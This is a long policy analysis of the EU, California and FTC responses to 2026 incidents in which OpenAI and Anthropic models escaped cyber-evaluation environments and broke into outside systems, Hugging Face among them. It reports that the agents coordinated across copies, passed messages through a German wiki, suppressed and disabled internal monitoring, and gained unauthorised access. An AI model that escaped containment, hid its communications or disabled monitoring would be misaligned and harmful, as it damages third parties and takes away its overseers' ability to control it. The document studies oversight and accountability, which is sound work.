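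On 21 July OpenAI said that the models were its own and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. One of the models that had escaped from its hacking test was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in Europe. But OpenAI said that an internal research model it had never released was mainly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Küsters concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from details presented at a security conference in early August, that many copies of the models had worked together and shared what they found.

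OpenAI released its account in stages. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI to publish the details of the hack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A few days later Hugging Face published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed. OpenAI's own update that day had seven bullet points, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later published a full technical report. In it, the company wrote that the security company CrowdStrike had helped validate the main findings, and that the research groups METR and Redwood Research had assessed the models' behaviour and would publish their own report.

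Anthropic found its incidents only by reviewing past test runs after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs, according to Fortune (2026), and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each of the three incidents, a Claude model working in or with an outside company's test environment reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. The intrusions dated back to April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed them, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

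Both companies told the Commission privately before they went public. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said on 31 July that the companies would report more and that the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". The official did not say how long before going public the companies had told the Commission. The timing matters for OpenAI because Hugging Face had announced the attack several days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. If OpenAI already knew by then that its models were involved, the Commission may have found out while Hugging Face was still trying to identify them.

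### The requests of August

Each of the AI Office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August, had the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the contents in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models:

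- how they stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen did not name the developers. She said the Commission had left some out because it had already been in close dialogue with them for months.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the summary of training data that the AI Act requires, or had not answered informal questions about copyright. They were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). A Reuters report carried in Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, instead said that the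 August questions to more than 30 companies were about safety and security, and that the copyright questions came later. Euractiv's account fits better with Mätzler's, in which developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

As Euractiv described them, the safety questions were about each company's general practices, not about what had happened at Hugging Face. The question on security came closest to the incident. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that this topic included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

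The copyright questions have little to do with safety, but they are good evidence that informal requests have limits, because some companies had not replied. Euractiv reported that a company that ignores a formal request will receive a second one, and faces a fine only if it ignores that too. Article 101 of the Act does not require a second request before a fine, so this seems to be the Commission's own practice. It gives companies some extra time, but a company that never answers can now be fined.

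### The questions about the incidents

By 12 October, Virkkunen had confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the companies that had to provide information, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Two days later, Euronews reported that the requests to the two American companies concerned the break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the break-ins, but the office had judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. By then, investigators in the United States were also demanding documents about the companies' safety incidents.

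The Commission does not appear to have said what the voluntary documents lacked, but its questions give some idea. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a spokesperson described them in November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel had discussed the same problem and recent incidents of loss of control at a special meeting on 9 October.

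| When it became public | Who received the request | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Model theft, outside evaluators, monitoring of use |
| August | More than 30 AI companies | Copyright and summaries of training data |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | The break-ins |
| November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Number of incidents, effects in the EU, changed practices, difficulty of monitoring |

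The last two rows may describe the same letters. Bloomberg dates the requests about the break-ins to October, so the spokesperson may have been explaining those requests in November rather than announcing new ones. Virkkunen may also have been describing the August requests when she spoke in Dublin on 14 October, because the topics she listed, "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", are the same as in the August round.

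On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a summary of the report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". The Commission had not announced any proceedings by 6 December, when Stanciuc wrote.

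### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The companies' obvious legal defence is that their models were still being tested. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then.

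Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said its drafters had never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Küsters also thinks the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because of the exemption for testing.

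The Commission seems to have two answers. The first came from an official who told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

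The comparison explains why the EU would want to investigate, but it does not establish that the Act allows it to. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market by supplying it commercially for the first time. A model that breaks into somebody's server has affected the market without being supplied to anyone. Article 2(8) excludes pre-market testing from the Act, but not testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that the test became real-world testing when the models reached live systems. This would also be difficult, since the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system for its intended purpose.

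The second answer is more promising. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may come from a model's development, sale and use. On this view, a developer breaks the law by failing to foresee that its test environment might not contain the model, even if the failure became visible during a test. Virkkunen took a similar position when she told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire life cycle.

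However, Article 55 applies only to models that count as general-purpose models under the Act. If OpenAI had put GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market before the test, the exemption for research before release no longer covered the model, and DIGITAL SME argues that OpenAI had a duty to secure it and to report serious incidents. OpenAI might reply that it tested a different version from the one it sold. The unreleased research model is a much harder case for the Commission, because the definition seems to exclude it. The Commission therefore needs to know what each model contributed to the break-in, and OpenAI's test logs are the best evidence of that. For Anthropic, the Commission would have to establish whether each of the three Claude models was on the EU market when it got into an outside system.

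The companies could also argue that a fine for what they did in April or July would be retroactive. Developers already had duties then, but the Commission's power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026, after the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure. A company could not make this argument about a misleading answer to the requests, because that violation would have taken place in the autumn.

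These arguments matter more for fines than for the requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so the AI Office may ask how they secure those models whether or not the exemption covers the break-ins. Both companies replied. A company that refused because of the exemption would risk a fine and then have to persuade the EU's courts that it was right. A developer that sold nothing in the EU and kept its models in-house would have a much better reason to refuse.

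An exemption for research makes sense because most experiments harm nobody outside the laboratory and many models never reach the market, so applying product rules to all of them would be wasteful. But a test of hacking ability sets a model to attack computers, and a failure there can hurt outsiders as much as a failure in a finished product. The anonymous official's position is a sensible compromise because it leaves ordinary research exempt. However, it would give the Commission no claim to information about a model that nearly escaped, which may be just as useful for preventing the next break-in. The EU's legislators could settle the matter by stating in the Act that the exemption ends when a model under test enters somebody else's systems.

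### What voluntary disclosure had left out

OpenAI and Anthropic told the public a good deal about the break-ins before anyone compelled them to. OpenAI's technical report, parts of which outside firms checked, goes well beyond the "short and plain" description that California requires in an incident report. Anthropic published the incidents when it could have kept quiet about the two organisations that had not noticed anything, and it urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

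But a company can disclose only what it has found, and these companies' monitoring missed a lot. Anthropic learned in July that its models had been inside other organisations' systems as early as April. In the separate incident on a German wiki, OpenAI's agents made about 18,000 posts over two months and used the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web notes that outside researchers discovered the posts, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught. The scientific panel's experts told Virkkunen they were worried about weak security and safety practices at the leading developers, which raised concerns that many incidents go unreported.

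Companies also choose when to report incidents. In early September, after the researchers' findings had come out, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", so the date would show whether OpenAI had reported promptly or only once the story was about to become public. Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take.

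The requests deal with some of these problems. A developer that knows of five incidents but has published only three must disclose the other two when asked for the total. The question about effects in the EU can also bring out unpublished information, since a company writing for a worldwide audience has little reason to list victims by country. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, whereas a misleading blog post would not by itself breach the Act's duty to answer truthfully.

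A company can answer truthfully and still be wrong if it has missed incidents. Three incidents in 141,000 test runs is about one in 47,000, assuming each occurred in a single run. The Commission would learn more by also asking which runs the company had searched, what the search was meant to detect, and how many of the results a person had read.

The replies are confidential, so nobody outside the Commission and the two companies can say how much information the requests obtained. The replies may describe undisclosed incidents or largely repeat the published reports. Bloomberg's story suggests that they did not settle the Commission's doubts. Officials may also want a formal case partly to establish that the Act covers escapes from testing, and if so, they might open one even if the answers were complete.

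Judging by what is public, the requests were a modest success. The Commission asked specific questions, and two of the world's largest AI developers answered within weeks or a few months, even though there was a serious argument that the Act did not cover the events.

### The call for independent verification

In November three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the leaders of the EU's member states. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow up its requests with its stronger powers where necessary, from testing models to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to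 be able to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

The second demand addresses the main weakness of a request for information, which is that the reply is just another statement by the company. The threat of a fine makes lying riskier only if officials can detect the lie. Otherwise, the Commission can only compare the company's statements with each other.

Officials can check OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident against Hugging Face's, because Hugging Face kept its own evidence and reconstructed more than 17,000 records. The report by METR and Redwood Research could provide a further check, although OpenAI arranged their assessment and they depended on it for access. An independent check would be most useful for two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered, because they had noticed nothing and may have little evidence of their own to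 compare with Anthropic's.

Random sampling would be a poor way to check Anthropic's count, because the incidents are so rare. If inspectors read 1,000 of the 141,000 test runs at random, they would have only about a 2% chance of finding any of the three incidents, again assuming one run per incident. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to read about 89,000 runs. Inspectors would do better to run their own automated search over all the records and read whatever it flagged.

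The AI Office has some of the skills for this. Most of its AI safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It could also call on the 60 experts of the scientific panel. Mätzler reports that the office has set up a tool for whistleblowers. Using it may take less effort than any search, since an employee who knows of an unreported incident can tell officials which records to ask for.

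The open letter's examples would help less with this problem. Figures on computing power show whether a model is large enough for the strictest duties to apply, and test results show what it can do, but neither would reveal an escape that the developer had missed. To find one, the Commission would need the records of the tests themselves. If it requested them, a developer might answer that they belong to research the Act exempts.

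## California's incident reports, subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI

The EU's AI Act exempts research on a model before its release. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, has no such exemption, so it applies even to unreleased models. But it requires developers to report only a few very serious kinds of incident, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was probably not one of them. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, used older and more general powers to investigate the break-in. He served a subpoena on OpenAI in September and sued the company in November.

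### What developers must report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about the same threshold as South Korea's. Some duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

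Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
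- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Legislators made the threshold for human harm easier to meet before they passed the bill. A July 2025 draft had set it at more than 100 deaths, according to a California Assembly (2025)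 committee analysis.

The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. The urgent reports due within 24 hours go to an appropriate authority, such as the police. A developer that learns more afterwards "may" file an amended report but does not have to. If it reports that a model has entered one company's systems and later finds that the model entered nine others, the state may never learn about those nine. Members of the public can report incidents too, but officials only have to review developers' reports.

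Large developers must normally submit summaries of their internal risk assessments every three months, but a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. Only officials with a specific need to know may see these summaries. California's public-records law does not cover the summaries or the incident reports, so journalists cannot use it to obtain them.

SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

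SB 53 does not include outside safety testers among the people to whom employees may report concerns. This could matter because OpenAI fired three safety employees around the time of the subpoena, allegedly for sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information, but the Associated Press reported that they dispute this. An employee who wants SB 53's protection would be safer taking a concern to Bonta's office than to an evaluator such as METR.

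The attorney general enforces the law, and a violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face

| Kind of incident | What happened at Hugging Face | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a model's weights that kills or injures someone | The models were the attackers, and there were no known injuries | No |
| A catastrophic risk that comes true | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no known damage near $1 billion | Probably not |
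| Loss of control that kills or injures someone | OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows a higher catastrophic risk | The models escaped from their test environment, perhaps without deceiving anyone | Arguable |

The $1 billion threshold is very high for an attack on one company. Nvidia bought all of Hugging Face for roughly $13 billion in September 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). To reach the threshold, the attack would have had to destroy property worth about a thirteenth of that price. A fall in the company's share value would not have counted, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly.

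The state's best argument would rest on the deception provision, but a model that escapes through a software flaw has not necessarily deceived anybody, though it has got around its developer's controls. The exception for tests would probably not help OpenAI, because the company was testing the models' ability to hack, not to deceive. The state would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. It could cite the attack on another company by hundreds of agents working together, which is some evidence of what they might do to a hospital or a power grid.

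OpenAI could therefore reasonably have concluded that it did not have to file a report. If it did have to, the report was due by 5 August at the latest, 15 days after the company publicly admitted the models were its own. The public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one, because the reports are confidential.

A later event fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If the agents did this by deception and in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it even if nobody outside the company was harmed. SB 53 may therefore require OpenAI to report agents that disabled its internal monitoring but not agents that attacked another company's servers.

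This odd result comes from late amendments to the bill. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that they limited the provisions on model weights and loss of control to cases of death or bodily injury. Without that limit, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the break-in.

### The Midas Project's allegation

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking a different part of SB 53 at least three times that year. This part requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI committed to giving each new model a "risk tier" from one to three for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*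 (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". The Midas Project replied to this kind of defence by pointing out that OpenAI does not assess loss of control under the older framework, though the summer's break-ins had made that danger the most prominent.

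The wording of SB 53 favours the Midas Project, as long as the newer document is the framework that the law requires. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the assessments it carried out under its framework, along with the results. OpenAI could not meet this requirement by assigning tiers privately. It may have a better defence for the preview of GPT-5.6, because giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as a release under SB 53. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million.

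The Midas Project noticed the missing tiers using only OpenAI's own publications, which is a good argument for requiring companies to publish such documents. But those publications cannot show whether OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control and left out the result, or never assessed it. An investigator would need the company's internal records to find out. SB 53 could help a little, since a developer that redacts part of a required publication must keep the unredacted version for five years.

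### The investigation and the subpoena

Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. On 30 September he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI about "incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI" and its models, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported that the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models. Bonta later said he had requested detailed information to evaluate each incident OpenAI knew about.

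His power to demand this did not depend on SB 53. California's attorney general normally issues such subpoenas under sections 11180 to 11191 of the state's Government Code, which let the heads of state departments demand documents and testimony on matters within their authority. The attorney general does not have to sue first or show that a company has broken the law. If the company does not comply, he can ask a state court to order it to.

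In a statement quoted by Duball, Bonta said that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing. He added that those that fail "can and should be held legally accountable", and that his office's inquiry would determine whether OpenAI had failed. OpenAI's lawyers therefore knew from the start that its answers might lead to a lawsuit.

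OpenAI did not immediately comment when Reuters asked about the subpoena, according to IT之家's *加州检察长向OpenAI发出传票，调查AI网络安全风险* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Reuters story. Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, had also asked OpenAI for information about the break-in.

On the day Bonta served the subpoena, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations about "misaligned activity" by its models, meaning behaviour contrary to the company's intentions. It notified organisations when a model had got past their security, or had harmed or might have harmed their website or service.

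OpenAI and California Attorney General Bonta disagree about how well the company cooperated. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", that these gave only general descriptions of some incidents, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged "constructively" with his office and will continue to share information.

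Neither account is enough to judge the dispute. Six and a half weeks is a short time to review records of more than 80 incidents, some of which may reveal weaknesses that other attackers could use. But OpenAI had already investigated many of them to write its notices, so it should have been able to provide at least a list with dates, causes and the organisations affected. A judge could have decided what OpenAI had to provide, but Bonta does not appear to have asked a court to enforce the subpoena before he sued.

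### The lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The lawsuit appears to be the first by a US state over the Hugging Face incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over other matters, mainly harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to children and other users.

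#### Misleading claims about safety

Bonta claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading its customers and the public. The company had said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that it deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

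The court will need to compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. A promise of "robust" monitoring is vague, and OpenAI can argue that a safeguard may fail even if its earlier description was accurate. A promise of constant oversight is easier to disprove, and the state would have a strong case if no person or automated system was watching the agents for much of the two and a half days they spent attacking Hugging Face. The test logs and staff messages would show who was watching, and these are the kind of records Bonta says he lacks.

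#### Public nuisance

The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers the community at large. Bonta argues that governments, businesses and ordinary people should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. He cites attacks on code databases, public information sites and foreign government databases of health information to show that Hugging Face was not an isolated case. Agents also gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems.

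This claim looks harder to prove, because much of the harm Bonta describes has not happened. The court would have to decide whether the danger from future tests is serious enough to support the claim, and OpenAI can argue that it has since strengthened its safeguards. The state could reply that more than 80 losses of control make another one likely. The details of those incidents also matter, because 80 brief visits to public websites would be much less alarming than 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

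#### Why the state relied on older laws

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance but not SB 53. Bonta can still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law allows claims based on violations of other statutes.

The older Unfair Competition Law suits this case better than SB 53 in some ways. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state generally does not have to prove that a company intended deception, and the statements need not concern a catastrophe. Bonta can therefore sue over ordinary promises about monitoring and secure test environments.

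#### What the state wants from the court

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance and give up profits from the practices he calls unlawful. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation.

The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the total would be $200,000 for each defendant, or $400,000 altogether. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took against Hugging Face, the total would be $44 million for each defendant, or $88 million altogether. Counting every misled customer could produce a much larger sum. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than the smaller penalties, because it might delay new releases.

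#### OpenAI's answer and the latest filings

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, Boone reported. Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

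Other developers, including Anthropic, have had similar incidents. This is a fair reason to investigate them too, but it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions. The independent reports help OpenAI's defence more, because they show that it let outsiders examine the incident.

Bonta defended the lawsuit in his 22 November newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

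### What a subpoena can reach that a report cannot

SB 53 specifies in advance which events developers must report, but Bonta could choose his questions after the event and change them as he learned more. OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of those incidents, since none is publicly known to have killed or injured anyone.

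A subpoena can also show whether managers continued testing despite warnings, which a developer could leave out of the short description in an incident report.

An investigator has to suspect something before sending a subpoena. Bonta opened his investigation after Hugging Face and OpenAI made the break-in public. If neither company had noticed it, he would have had no reason to investigate. The subpoena also went to only one developer, so it could not show whether OpenAI loses control of its agents more often than its competitors do.

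The process was also slow. The attack took place in July, and in mid-November Bonta was still complaining that he lacked the details. A report would have been due within 15 days of the attack's discovery, early enough to warn other organisations while attackers might still have been able to exploit the same weaknesses.

California would benefit from a wider reporting duty alongside the subpoena power. The legislature could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system, whether or not anyone is hurt. This rule would be clearer than asking developers to judge whether an incident shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. If each of 80 reports took an employee a full day, the work would fill about a third of that person's working year, which should not burden a large developer much. Investigators could then reserve subpoenas for incidents that the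 reports did not explain.

Under such a duty, developers would still not report incidents they fail to discover. Because SB 53's deadline starts at discovery, a company with poor monitoring also gets more time to report. If a company wrongly decides that an incident does not qualify, officials may not learn of the mistake unless an employee, a victim or an investigator reveals it.

### How the lawsuit may affect later disclosures

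OpenAI told Bonta's investigators about the losses of control, and his complaint cites the number of them as evidence that the company endangers the public. The complaint also cites two reports that OpenAI published, an October report about agents disabling monitoring and a November research report that found more capable models harder to supervise.

Another developer's lawyers could advise it to answer only the exact questions in a subpoena and to publish less research about its failures. They might also advise engineers not to write frank accounts of an incident. This could do the most damage, because the company's staff use such accounts to prevent the next failure, and outsiders would not know that anything was missing.

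A developer might also draw the opposite lesson and hand over a full list of incidents at once. Bonta holds OpenAI's alleged secrecy against it, and he says that the extent of its violations remains unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". A full list might protect a developer from the same accusation, but whether providing one is wise depends on whether it would have kept Bonta from suing OpenAI or only given him better evidence.

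After Bonta served the subpoena, OpenAI published both of the reports that he later quoted in his complaint, which suggests that the threat of a lawsuit did not stop it from disclosing information. But it published them before he filed the complaint, and it also had customers and other governments to reassure. Its disclosures after 16 November would be a better test, particularly if it discovers an incident that nobody outside the company has noticed.

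The legislature has partly separated the office that receives incident reports from the one that sues. In the July 2025 draft, the attorney general would have run the reporting system, according to the California Assembly, but the final law gave it to the Office of Emergency Services. The separation is limited because the attorney general enforces SB 53, and the law allows both him and the emergency office to pass incident reports to other authorities, which implies that he can see them. A developer that files a report therefore cannot safely assume that only emergency officials will see it.

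Federal law gives air accident investigations stronger protection. People who sue for damages after a crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, so they have to prove the facts in other ways. California could adopt a similar rule for incident reports under SB 53, while leaving the attorney general free to subpoena the underlying logs and messages. Developers would then risk less by reporting early, but they could not use a report to keep damaging facts from him.

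The same protection would make less sense for answers to the attorney general's own subpoenas. He issues them partly to find out whether a company has broken the law. If he could not use the answers in court, a company could protect itself by confessing to him first. A state would need a separate investigator, modelled on the transport board, to get candid answers about causes.

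## The Federal Trade Commission's orders and Congress's letters

Congress has not passed a law like California's SB 53, so federal officials who wanted facts about the 2026 break-ins also relied on older, general powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can compel companies to answer its questions. Members of Congress sent letters, which a company may ignore unless a committee issues a subpoena.

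### The FTC's two kinds of demand

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order a company to file "annual or special" reports or answer specific questions in writing. The FTC can use these orders to study a whole industry without suspecting any particular company. If it suspects a company of unfair or deceptive practices, it sends a civil investigative demand, the only compulsory tool that the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows in such cases. The table is based on the FTC's (2025) overview of these powers.

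| | Section 6(b) order | Civil investigative demand |
|---|---|---|
| Usual purpose | Studying an industry | Investigating possible violations |
| What the FTC can require | Written reports and answers about a company's business and practices | Existing documents, objects, written answers and oral testimony |
| How a company can object | A petition to the FTC to narrow or cancel the order | The same |
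| What follows a refusal | A court order, and a daily penalty after a notice and 30 days' grace | A court order, then punishment for contempt |

The full Commission rules on these petitions, so a company first has to appeal to the body that is questioning it.

Neither the FTC's 6(b) orders nor Congress's letters carry a large fine. The penalty for ignoring a 6(b) order is roughly $700 a day, or about $255,000 a year. The serious risk comes if a judge orders the company to comply and it still refuses. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine an AI developer up to 3% of its turnover without going to court first.

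With 6(b) orders, the FTC could ask every large chatbot company how many worrying accounts it had found in six months and how many it had reported to the police. Nobody had those figures when Canadians were arguing about the decision OpenAI had made before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. With a civil investigative demand, the FTC could obtain one company's misuse logs, for instance if it suspected the company of lying about how closely it monitored users.

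According to the text of the Act on govinfo, the FTC may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from companies, but it can share them with federal and state law enforcement agencies that undertake to keep them confidential. California's attorney general complained that OpenAI had given him only general descriptions of some incidents. He could therefore ask the FTC for its copies of OpenAI's records.

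### The study of chatbots and children

In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta (which owns Instagram), OpenAI, Snap and xAI. All three commissioners voted for the study, which concerns chatbots that act as companions. In its announcement, the FTC said it wanted to know how the companies:

- make money from users' engagement;
- process what users type and generate replies;
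- design and approve chatbot characters;
- test for harm before and after release;
- reduce harm, particularly to children;
- tell users and parents about risks and data collection;
- enforce their own rules, such as age limits;
- use or share personal information from conversations.

The companies also had to supply examples of outputs on sensitive topics and statistics on sensitive conversations with minors, according to Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*. These requests are harder to evade than Japan's questions to X about Grok.

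According to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*, each company had 45 days to respond after receiving its order, so the deadline would have been around the end of October 2025. In June 2026, almost eight months later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and that data was already arriving. The FTC had therefore probably granted extensions or agreed to receive the answers in stages.

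Ferguson expected to publish the report in 2027. He said a 6(b) study usually takes about five years, and that the FTC had chosen only a few companies so that the report would not describe an industry that had since changed. A study that puts the same questions to ten or more companies also needs clearance from the White House budget office. The FTC can work faster. In January 2025 it published a staff report on cloud companies' investments in AI developers (FTC, 2025). Bitdefender called the chatbot study the FTC's second major AI inquiry in under two years, so the cloud study must have taken at most about 16 months.

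Ferguson hoped the report would help legislators, but by the time he spoke, at least seven states had already restricted how chatbots interact with minors. Families had also filed at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies.

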